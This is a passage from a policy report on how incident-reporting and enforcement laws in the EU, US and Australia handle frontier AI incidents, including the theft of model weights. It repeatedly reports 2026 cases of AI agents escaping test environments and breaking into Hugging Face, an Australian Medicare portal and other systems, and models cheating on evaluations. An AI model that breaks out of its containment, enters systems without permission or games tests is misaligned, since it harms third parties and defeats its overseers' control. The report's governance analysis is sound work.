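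Bastians and Herbosch consider the breach reportable anyway. Much depends on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather reliable data. An accidental escape onto Hugging Face's servers does not meet that definition, so the exemption can still apply.

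The Commission has answered this in two ways. In September it told the news service MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. In October a Commission official gave a narrower answer, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

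If internal testing counts as market placement, the developer must secure its test environment from the start. Under the October position, the duty to contain an agent would begin only after the agent had escaped, which is workable for incident reports but makes little sense for security. The Commission's questions fit the first position better, since according to Constantin they include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

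Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered an agent that had escaped. Uuk argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such agents. Article 55 gives him some support because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model, a duty that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A company could reply that the duty concerns new versions of models it already sells.

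The Hugging Face case may be easier than the next one because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for models not yet on the market could not cover it, even if the exemption covered the unreleased model. The company's argument would be considerably stronger if a test involved only an unreleased model.

The victim's location could also matter. An agent that opens files on an Australian government website has no obvious effect on the EU market, so under the October position OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Medicare breach to the AI Office. No court has ruled on the exemption, but the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, the subject of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), may eventually produce a firmer answer.

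### The Medicare breach under Australian law

HeadTopics writes that the agent got into the Medicare data "without breaking any current law", but doesn't attribute this to a court, a prosecutor or a named lawyer. Information Age reports that several Australian AI experts disagreed and called for OpenAI to be prosecuted.

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is very weak evidence about whether OpenAI committed one. The victim was the government, so any of several agencies could have made the report. A minister who thinks the existing law is too weak may also prefer changing it to losing a case under it.

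A prosecution would still have been difficult. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff apparently intended the agent to collect health statistics and learned of the breach only in August. The Code allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but prosecutors would need evidence of that culture from inside OpenAI, because one agent's behaviour would be weak evidence of it.

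OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a duty to report either. Australia's critical infrastructure law requires the operator of the affected systems to report an incident. Its privacy law requires the organisation that held the personal information to give notice, and the agent had not taken any personal information. The government's November plan would require developers to report incidents, but it is not yet a bill.

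### Near misses and repeated small incidents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The laws in force mostly require reports only of harm. California makes an exception for deception, but the Hugging Face breach shows how hard that exception is to meet.

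OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That month its agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses and minor breaches, officials might have known about both before July. They might still not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI had more information than any official and continued testing.

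Another gap is that no state act requires a company to consider minor incidents together. By October, according to Punto Informatico, the Commission's Virkkunen could list cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. In one, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. None of these events clearly meets the state definition.

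Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, find the same weakness in the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems. The guidance assumes that an incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. Their counterexamples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to each other without any agreement between the sellers, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out nearly a trillion dollars in minutes. The criticism also applies to the Hugging Face incident, where hundreds of agents shared what they found, but all of them belonged to OpenAI, so it was at least clear which company should report.

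European cybersecurity law already has a rule that legislators could adapt for AI agents. Under a 2024 regulation that implements NIS2 for cloud providers and similar companies, incidents count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent cause and together exceed a threshold for financial loss. The financial threshold would be the wrong test for AI agents, though, because the May and June incidents probably caused very little financial loss.

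### Irreversible harm

A report that a model's weights have been stolen is useful mainly in the first days, while the developer and the police may still be able to trace the copy or warn others about what it can do. The state acts require a report only after an injury, which could come months later. Arnold and Llerena argue that theft of a model and loss of control should be reportable even without harm.

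The AI Act, by contrast, makes irreversibility a condition for reporting. Disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible, so a company could argue that it need not report a hospital network outage that ended after two days. Developers that signed the Code would probably still have to report it as a cybersecurity breach.

### Models in internal use, and thin reports

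Developers are often the first and most skilled users of their own models. Arnold and Llerena expect the models inside a company to be more capable than those on sale and to run with fewer safeguards, at least during tests of dangerous abilities. They expect the gap to grow as companies use AI to speed up their research. The state acts count incidents with unreleased models, so the problem with them is the narrow definition, while the problem in the EU is the exemption for testing.

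California's legislators exempted assessments of internal-use risk from public disclosure, so only the state sees summaries of them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for also restricting what officials may share from such assessments. A state agency that received an alarming summary might be unable to send it to the federal officials best placed to act on it.

Even when state law requires a report, Arnold and Llerena say, the report need include little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials could not have judged from such a report how hard it was to escape OpenAI's test environment, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, how long detection took, or whether there had been earlier signs. The EU requires more detail, and its AI Office could demand answers when OpenAI's first documents did not satisfy it. California's Office of Emergency Services has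 no such power under SB 53, though the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. These would include unexpected events, events that reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and events that expose a failure of safety or security. They think such a wide definition is manageable because the reports would be short. Legislators could keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures and let an agency adjust the details by regulation.

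*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends seven changes. Reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would require an independent investigation, which neither the EU nor California requires now. Companies would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and share the lessons, and officials would check that companies had made the fixes. Kara also recommends trialling safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

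The remaining recommendation is to attribute agents more reliably, so that investigators can tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. A smaller victim might never have noticed an agent in its systems, let alone traced it to a company. The recommendation on data matters for a similar reason, because a duty to keep logs is much less useful if the developer stores them where agents can falsify them.

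Most of these changes would have produced a report on the Hugging Face incident. They would have helped less in Australia, because OpenAI did not find the Medicare breach for almost two months, and GovAI's list does not include a duty to monitor agents. Such monitoring is difficult. Küsters notes that detecting misbehaviour in the record of one run is very different from raising an alarm across millions of runs.

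### Too many reports, and less testing

Officials have reason to fear receiving too many reports. Taylor Wessing describes the high reporting threshold in the EU's draft guidance as a way to prevent this. METR, in a report that Arnold and Llerena quote, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If every attempt were reportable, an agency could receive thousands of notices, and its staff might miss a serious one.

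However, at most a few dozen companies train frontier models, while CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover hundreds of thousands of organisations. Officials could also accept periodic summaries of minor events and a single report for all the agents in an incident. Other industries manage a high volume of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems.

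A rule could also require a developer to report whenever its agent enters someone else's system without permission, but not when it cheats inside a test. Under this rule, the public cases of 2026 would have produced a handful of reports per company. It would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents, and nobody would have had to define deception. It would not cover an agent stopped at the last barrier, but developers could include such cases in their periodic summaries.

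The worry about testing is harder to answer. A company that tests its models aggressively will find more misbehaviour, so a broad duty could make it look worse and expose it to more penalties. The state acts exclude behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke, probably for this reason. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem with duties that depend on a company's own risk assessments, since a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They would set minimum requirements for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

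Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine is less likely to report candidly. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that can lead to audits. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Australia's plan seems likely to combine the two aims.

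The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, likewise distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing with governments, which it describes as informal, ongoing and shaped by mutual agreement. Near misses might fit the voluntary channel well, but in 2026 OpenAI and Google both took weeks to volunteer information after real intrusions, so faster notice of near misses seems unlikely.

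OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The annual review the act requires covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, so widening the definition of a critical safety incident would need a new bill.

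## Whether one country can change what a foreign developer does

Even if a legislature widened its definitions so that developers had to report every break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a developer abroad could still ignore the law. When a country's law applies to a foreign company, the country's officials still cannot seize the company's property abroad, and foreign courts rarely do it for them. American courts regularly enforce foreign judgments over private debts, but the uniform acts most US states have adopted for this purpose exclude fines. A Greek regulator therefore cannot simply ask a New York court to collect one.

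A government therefore needs help from the company's home state, or something within its borders that the company values. Governments have tried several such tools on foreign technology companies, mostly over personal data and online content. Those cases are the best evidence of how the tools would work for frontier AI.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs it collected online. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Between 2022 and 2024, the authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. In 2023 France added €5.2 million because Clearview had ignored its order. Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the law does not apply to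 it. There is no public sign that it has paid any of the fines.

Britain has had no more success against Clearview. Its privacy regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply. After more than three years, the two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction to prescribe, meaning whether Britain could apply its law to Clearview at all, and nobody had tested whether Britain could enforce the fine.

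An American court had much more effect. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois under the state's biometric data law. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. This supports the view that the developer's home country matters most, at least for a company with no business elsewhere. The largest frontier developers differ from Clearview because they have offices and paying customers in Europe.

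### Local subsidiaries and representatives

A regulator can collect a fine from a local subsidiary. Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. The companies have challenged most of the large Irish fines in court, so collection is slow. But they cannot ignore the regulator as Clearview did. A developer can limit its exposure by keeping little money in the country. Basing fines on worldwide turnover raises the amount owed but does not add local assets to pay it.

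Requiring a foreign company to appoint a local representative gives officials someone to contact. The GDPR requires this of many companies without an EU office, and in 2021 the Dutch authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for not having a representative. Collecting the fine required finding the company, which had not provided an address. An English court ruled the same year that a GDPR representative is not liable for the company's own violations, so the representative is mostly a point of contact.

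India's 2021 rules for large social media platforms require a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution if the platform breaks the rules. A similar requirement for frontier developers would get a company's attention, but it would also put a local employee at risk of punishment for security decisions made in California.

### Exclusion from the market

Brazil has shown that shutting a foreign company out of a national market can work quickly. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over court orders to block accounts and refused to name a new legal representative. A Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite company with the same controlling owner, and the court took about 18 million reais from the two companies. X named a representative, blocked the accounts,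 paid its fines and was back online within six weeks.

Regulators have won concessions from AI companies too. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company shut off ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice, and it resumed them in April after changing how it handled data. But in Italy, DeepSeek told the privacy authority that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

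These concessions are all easy to check from outside, since anyone in Italy could see whether the form existed. But people there cannot see whether a developer in San Francisco lets one engineer copy model weights without a second approval. Exclusion may therefore be enough to make a company promise better security, but the government would need another way to check whether it had kept the promise.

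### Banks, public buyers and cloud hosts

Some governments put pressure on a foreign supplier through its local customers. The EU does this through banks and insurers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical if much of the sector depends on them. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly sells AI models.

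A bank may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation. Supervisors can then demand documents and carry out inspections. If the supplier refuses, supervisors can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, or at most about half a percent of a year's turnover. Supervisors can only recommend security changes. But if the supplier rejects a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their contracts with it, and the banks will obey because they need their licences.

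A frontier developer could come under DORA if enough banks relied directly on its models. DORA's record on foreign suppliers is still short, and supervisors mainly want banks to keep operating, so they might care more about an outage than about a theft of weights. The United Arab Emirates takes a simpler approach. Schwab and colleagues report that its central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally non-binding, but that financial institutions risk their licences if they ignore it.

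Governments are also large customers. According to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed, Japan's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI creates no enforceable duty, but suppliers comply because they want contracts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that countries without frontier developers use binding, reciprocal procurement. A government can set purchasing conditions without jurisdiction over the developer, but they apply only to companies that want the contract, and probably only to the product sold. Anthropic's failed contract negotiation with the Pentagon suggests that a developer may give up even a very large customer over terms it dislikes.

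Orders to local cloud hosts are the most direct of these tools. Developers sell much of their service through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have data centres in many countries, and a host with local buildings and staff will usually obey the local authorities. An order could stop a model from running in a data centre in Frankfurt within hours. But the developer could then serve the same customers from Virginia, unless the government also had internet providers block the service. Countries without large data centres cannot use this tool.

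Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers and internet providers stop dealing with a website. The Act covers online content rather than AI security, but its early enforcement shows how an American company may respond. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its questions. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay.

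### Inspectors and police abroad

Inspectors probably have to visit a developer to check its security properly. DORA allows EU inspectors to visit a supplier outside the EU if the supplier consents and the host state's authority has been notified and does not object. Under the same conditions, European inspectors could visit an American laboratory only while both the company and the US government were willing.

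The United States once obtained that kind of consent by threatening to withdraw market access. For years China did not let American inspectors examine the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from US exchanges if China kept refusing. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the American regulator reported full access. Few countries have a market that another state values as much as China valued access to New York's.

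Inspectors also need to know what to look for. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that the EU lacks the capacity to assess systems built elsewhere, so it will probably rely on methods from the countries that build them, mainly the United States. The Commission's planned test environments would weaken this argument as it applies to evaluating models, but not to inspecting buildings.

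Police can request evidence from abroad under mutual legal assistance treaties, but the process is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by the US President estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Britain and Australia have newer agreements that let their police order data directly from American providers in serious cases. Police may not use these agreements to target US persons, a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States. Australian police could therefore use their agreement to seek the ChatGPT conversations of a suspected foreign hacker, but not to investigate OpenAI itself.

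Extradition applies to people rather than companies and generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The failure-to-prevent offence that Australia is considering has no obvious American equivalent for AI, and the version under discussion applies to companies. Australia could in principle make directors liable too. An executive who stayed in California would probably be safe from extradition, but might risk arrest or extradition when travelling abroad.

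### Published weights, foreign tests and small markets

None of these tools can recall weights that a developer has published. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. By the end of that month, when the Italian authority acted against the company, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds, so blocking DeepSeek left the model available. In February the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. A government can order local hosts to remove a dangerous model, but it cannot find every copy on private computers. The useful time to act is before publication, when only the developer's home state can compel the developer to comply, although a developer with foreign sales may listen to other governments.

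A country has less leverage over a foreign developer that tests its models elsewhere and has no customers there. If an American start-up with no sales in Australia let an agent escape into an Australian hospital's computer systems, Australia could not shut the company out of its market or fine a local subsidiary, so it would depend on American prosecutors or regulators. Australia's November plan could cover OpenAI's tests only because OpenAI also sells its products there.

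A small country that imposes security rules may lose access to a developer's models instead of gaining safety. Suppose meeting the rules costs a developer $20 million a year and its customers there bring in $5 million in profit. The developer will leave unless other countries have the same rules and it can spread the cost across them. Some of the cost may come from the risk of a fine or publicity rather than from the security work.

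Companies have withheld products even from wealthy markets. Since August 2023 Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law, while Google negotiated an annual payment of C$100 million. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU, a market of 450 million consumers. Such restrictions mostly affect honest users. A hospital's security team will probably follow them, but someone planning a cyberattack can disguise their location or download Llama 4 and ignore the licence.

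### Whether compliance can be split by market

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules to other countries, either because governments copy them or because companies apply them everywhere. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes this from the law's extraterritorial application. The AI Act applies to a Californian company that sells a model in France, but it does not require the company to protect people in Kenya, who benefit only if the company finds it easier to treat everyone alike.

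In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Joel Christoph, who praised the AI Office's powers, doubted that the EU's AI rules would change what companies do elsewhere. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and keeping a weaker parallel system for other countries then made no economic sense. He argues that AI compliance is easier to divide, because a company can offer the same trained model everywhere while giving European customers full risk assessments and others the legal minimum. Two sets of documents cost little once a company has paid for the model. He makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, but thinks the EU could shape practice only if it specified its requirements early enough.

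Iradukunda makes the opposite case, which the study also summarises, in an October 2025 piece for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice operate on the model, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, also considers wholly separate AI products for Europe infeasible, but he sees this as a political problem because it turns European rules into rules for American laboratories.

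Both sides have a point, because a developer could confine some of the Code's duties to Europe much more easily than others.

| Duty under the Code | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Hardly, since a thief could copy them from the least secure place that holds them |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining two versions |
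| Filtering requests and answers | Yes, because the filters run alongside the model |
| Evaluating the model before release | The knowledge is useful everywhere, but the developer could act on it only in Europe |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, easily |

In 2026, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos shared an underlying system but had different safeguards for different customers, so a developer could also vary safeguards by country. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach before announcing it, but took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it. Some duties, such as securing model weights, would have to be the same everywhere, and these are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

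Researchers could cheaply test part of the disagreement by sending the same dangerous requests to the same model from accounts inside and outside the EU. More refusals in Europe would support Christoph's account. They could also record whether developers postpone a release everywhere or only in Europe when the Code's evaluations take longer than planned. The Commission, unlike academics, can demand the company records needed to show whether signatories changed their weight-security controls in American data centres because of the Code.

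Equal treatment would not prove that the Code caused it. The leading companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow theirs. Leicht is unsure how much the Code adds to SB 53. Comparing signatories with Meta, which did not sign the Code, would help a little, but Article 55 and SB 53 also apply to Meta.

Regulators elsewhere might use documents written for Europe in any case. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, February 2026) describes compliance staff choosing whether to write documents for Europe alone or ones that other regulators can use. Christoph wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation, stating which version evaluators tested, what access they had and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Canberra or Tokyo could then decide whether to accept the result without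 repeating the test. That would give other countries better information about a model, but it would not make the model safer.

Governments have copied the AI Act less than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and singled out Peru for passing laws that echo the Act without the oversight to enforce them. Switzerland has little AI law of its own, which an expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributes to its reliance on the AI Act's reach abroad. That policy makes sense if Iradukunda is right, but if Christoph is right, a Swiss hospital might get the same model as a German one but with weaker filters and no incident reports.

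### Trade pressure from Washington

The United States has treated many foreign rules for technology companies as trade barriers. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American companies. He broke off trade talks with Canada that June over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that had digital taxes or regulations. The chip restrictions may be a more serious threat than the tariffs to a country that wants to build AI data centres.

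The pressure continued after the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025. The US Trade Representative's office named nine companies that could face fees or restrictions in the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's online content law, from entering the United States. After the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in response that new trade investigations under a different law would cover discrimination against American technology companies.

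These disputes concerned taxes, competition and online content. Washington might be more willing to accept a foreign rule on securing model weights, since it also wants to keep them from spies and thieves. But the administration has opposed AI rules passed by US states, as CSIS describes, so it does not object only to foreign regulators.

Governments have responded differently to US pressure. In November 2025 South Korea promised the United States that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. The EU has continued to fine American companies. Australia still announced its frontier AI plan in November 2026, after a breach of its own systems gave it a reason that was hard to call protectionist.

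### Governing use instead

Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, sees this pressure as a reason for countries without frontier developers to stop trying to control how others build models. He thinks that the Code's safety chapter implements the AI Act well, but that once a rule becomes a real burden, a developer can enlist the American government against it, and Europe will have to choose between enforcing the rule and avoiding retaliation. He says the GDPR succeeded because officials negotiated it before most politicians cared about the subject, an advantage that AI rules no longer have. He adds that foreign rules make safety regulation look "European-style" to Americans, which hurts its chances in the one country that can directly regulate most frontier developers.

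He thinks these countries should focus on how their own people and institutions use AI, and on defending them against misuse. A government worried about AI-assisted attacks could fund stronger defences for its hospitals without anyone's permission. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes a related economic argument that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI.

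Rules on the use of AI are easier to enforce than rules on its development. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out that a state needs no foreign cooperation to penalise companies that deploy AI on its territory. Those companies are likely to be numerous and fairly small, so they have less power to resist than a frontier developer. Companies that obey the rules will want their competitors to obey them too. They also benefit from safer models, so they have a reason to support rules for developers.

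Schwab and colleagues reply that the countries they studied have already made the change Leicht recommends. Most of their provisions concern purchasing, public administration, online platforms and financial firms rather than the training of models. This is a good answer to the claim that these governments have spent their effort on regulating developers in San Francisco, but a weaker answer to Leicht, who mainly objects to what AI safety organisations lobby for. A count of legal provisions cannot show whether that lobbying is wasted or whether rules on use prevent much harm. The study does point to a step that governments can take without an international agreement, which is to give their existing AI institutes the power to act on evaluation findings.

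The incidents of 2026 pose problems for both positions. Nobody in Australia had deployed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so a rule on use would have applied to nobody. Following Leicht's advice to strengthen defences might have kept the agent out, whatever OpenAI did. But a government cannot secure every hospital and small business to the standard of its own best systems, while the developer can prevent many such incidents at once by containing its agents.

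Leicht has a much more expensive proposal for countries that want direct control. Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that he wants allied democracies to build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. They would then have a developer whose staff, servers and weights were within their own borders. The yearly cost would be less than a fifth of what the Carnegie Endowment expected America's biggest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. Leicht argued in the interview that countries without frontier models will bear most of the risks of AI and receive few of the benefits.

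## Conflicting and overlapping national rules

A developer that sells its models worldwide has to deal with every government that regulates them, including those with little power to enforce their rules. Supporters of the fifth view therefore think states should agree on common rules, or at least accept compliance with one another's rules in place of their own. How much this would help depends on how badly the current rules conflict.

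### One theft, three markets

Suppose attackers copy the weights of a frontier model from a large developer in California in March 2027. The company has customers in New York, the EU and Australia, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It notices the copying on a Monday, and nobody has yet used the stolen model to hurt anyone.

| Law and status in early December 2026 | Who must hear | Trigger | Deadline | Duty in this case? |
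|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Office of Emergency Services | The theft leads to death or injury | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The theft leads to death or injury | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing this | No |
| US securities rules (in force) | Investors, through a public filing | The company decides the theft is material to them | 4 business days after that decision | Only if its shares trade in the US |
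| CIRCIA (no duty until the final rule takes effect) | CISA | A substantial incident | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Not unless the rule has taken effect |
| EU AI Act with the Code (in force) | AI Office | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware | Yes, and arguably for companies that did not sign |
| EU's NIS2 (in force through national laws) | National cybersecurity authority | A significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 | Only if it counts as a cloud provider |
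| Australian law (in force) | Nobody | None | None | No |
| Australia's plan (no bill yet) | The government | Undecided | "Rapidly" | Undecided |

By Saturday the developer would have to report to the AI Office. If it counts as a cloud provider, it would also have sent two reports to a national cybersecurity authority by then, because a 2024 EU regulation treats a cloud provider's loss of trade secrets as a significant incident. So the clearest overlap is between two EU laws. No American or Australian AI law would require the company to tell anyone. If its shares trade in New York, investors might learn of the theft even if California's emergency office never receives a report.

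More duties arise if the attackers took something besides the weights. EU privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a loss of personal data. A Pentagon contractor also has 72 hours if the breach affected protected defence information, according to Mondaq. If someone later used the stolen weights to injure a person, California and New York would each require a report too.

### Duplicate reports and what they cost

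The best evidence on duplication comes from ordinary cybersecurity law in the United States. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal incident-reporting requirements, some of them only proposed. Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* reports that 45 were already in effect, across 22 agencies. Later congressional hearings cited 54.

GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, published a broader count in *Cybersecurity Regulations* in July 2026. The report lists 117 regulations, 80 of which have the same kind of reporting requirement as at least one other, according to MLex's *US GAO says multiple sectors subject to potentially duplicative cybersecurity rules* (2026). GAO also counted reports on security plans and audits, so the two counts don't show that incident reporting grew. Companies told GAO in 2025 that definitions were inconsistent and demands for information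 too heavy, Cybersecurity Dive reported. GAO also warned that a company may have to undergo several audits that differ in scope and method.

These figures count rules and don't measure the cost of complying with them. When CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in 2024, it estimated that companies would spend about $1.4 billion on it over eleven years, or roughly $4,400 for each of the 316,000 or so organisations covered. Industry groups have complained about the cost, so their estimates would presumably be higher. An average across so many organisations of different sizes is also a poor guide to what OpenAI would spend.

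CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules contains no estimate of what overlap costs developers. Public argument is mostly about the number of laws, and any estimate that exists has had little part in it. By a crude calculation, if three reports each occupied ten people for a week, at $5,000 per person, the company would spend $150,000, or 0.03 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer classed as "large". The lost time could matter more, since the engineers who can explain the breach to officials are also the ones trying to trace the copy.

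Reviews of safety practices are likely to cost more than incident reports. According to The Paypers, New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced models and help review the frameworks companies submit. Illinois will require a private audit from 2028, and the EU's Code expects outside evaluation of new frontier models. All three groups of reviewers could ask one developer for overlapping documents in the same year, and nothing yet obliges any of them to accept another's findings.

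### Differing definitions

A company can't send the same report everywhere if laws differ on whether an incident must be reported. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the terms on which California's duties depend, have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. After the theft, the developer would report a serious incident to the EU while its lawyers concluded that California law required no report. Both positions would be correct, though a plaintiff might later make them look inconsistent.

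The laws also cover different models. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, only three models exceeded California's threshold and around fifteen more fell between it and the EU's lower one. If someone stole one of those fifteen, the EU duty would still apply, but the developer would have no obligation to New York under the RAISE Act, even if people died, unless it had also trained a bigger model. The estimates probably miss some recent models, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used.

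Specialist papers describe the American reporting trigger differently. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes it as theft that results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage", while the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) covers only death or bodily injury. If criminals used stolen weights to empty a bank account, the company would have to report the theft only under the first wording. The narrower wording matches the act's reporting provisions.

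### Duties that a company can't meet together

Many apparent conflicts are only differences in strictness. Federal officials proposed in January 2025 that contractors report some incidents within eight hours, while the Pentagon's existing rule allows 72. Mondaq calls the two inconsistent, but a company that reports within eight hours satisfies both. Likewise, a developer that met the EU's five-day deadline everywhere would also meet California's fifteen-day deadline.

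National rules conflict when one state orders what another forbids. The American export order of June 2026 came close to creating such a conflict, because it barred any foreign national from using two Anthropic models, while the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to test it. The Commission did not yet have that power in late June. If it had, and had demanded access, Anthropic would have needed an American licence for European officials to comply with both governments. The Commission might have remained interested in the models even if Anthropic had withdrawn them from the EU. Australia's planned independent evaluations could create the same conflict if the evaluators were Australians.

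Courts have not always excused companies from obeying one country's law when another country's law forbids it. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that an American court could order French companies to produce evidence even though a French statute made it a crime to hand it over. Judges may take the foreign prohibition into account, but the company still risks being penalized in one country or the other.

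Disclosure rules can also conflict with the need for secrecy. An investigator may want a thief to believe that nobody has noticed the theft, while American securities rules require a public filing within days. The US Attorney General can delay the filing by 30 days on national security or public safety grounds, then by another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances by 60 more. That power covers only the filing to investors. If American counter-intelligence officers asked the developer to keep the theft from the EU's AI Office as well, their request probably wouldn't excuse a late report to that office.

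### Events that nobody has to report

The most serious problem shown in the table is that most of the authorities in the example would have no right to hear about the theft.

The 24-hour rule in the American state acts does not fill this gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents. A developer that expected an attack with its stolen model the next day would not have to report anything under these provisions.

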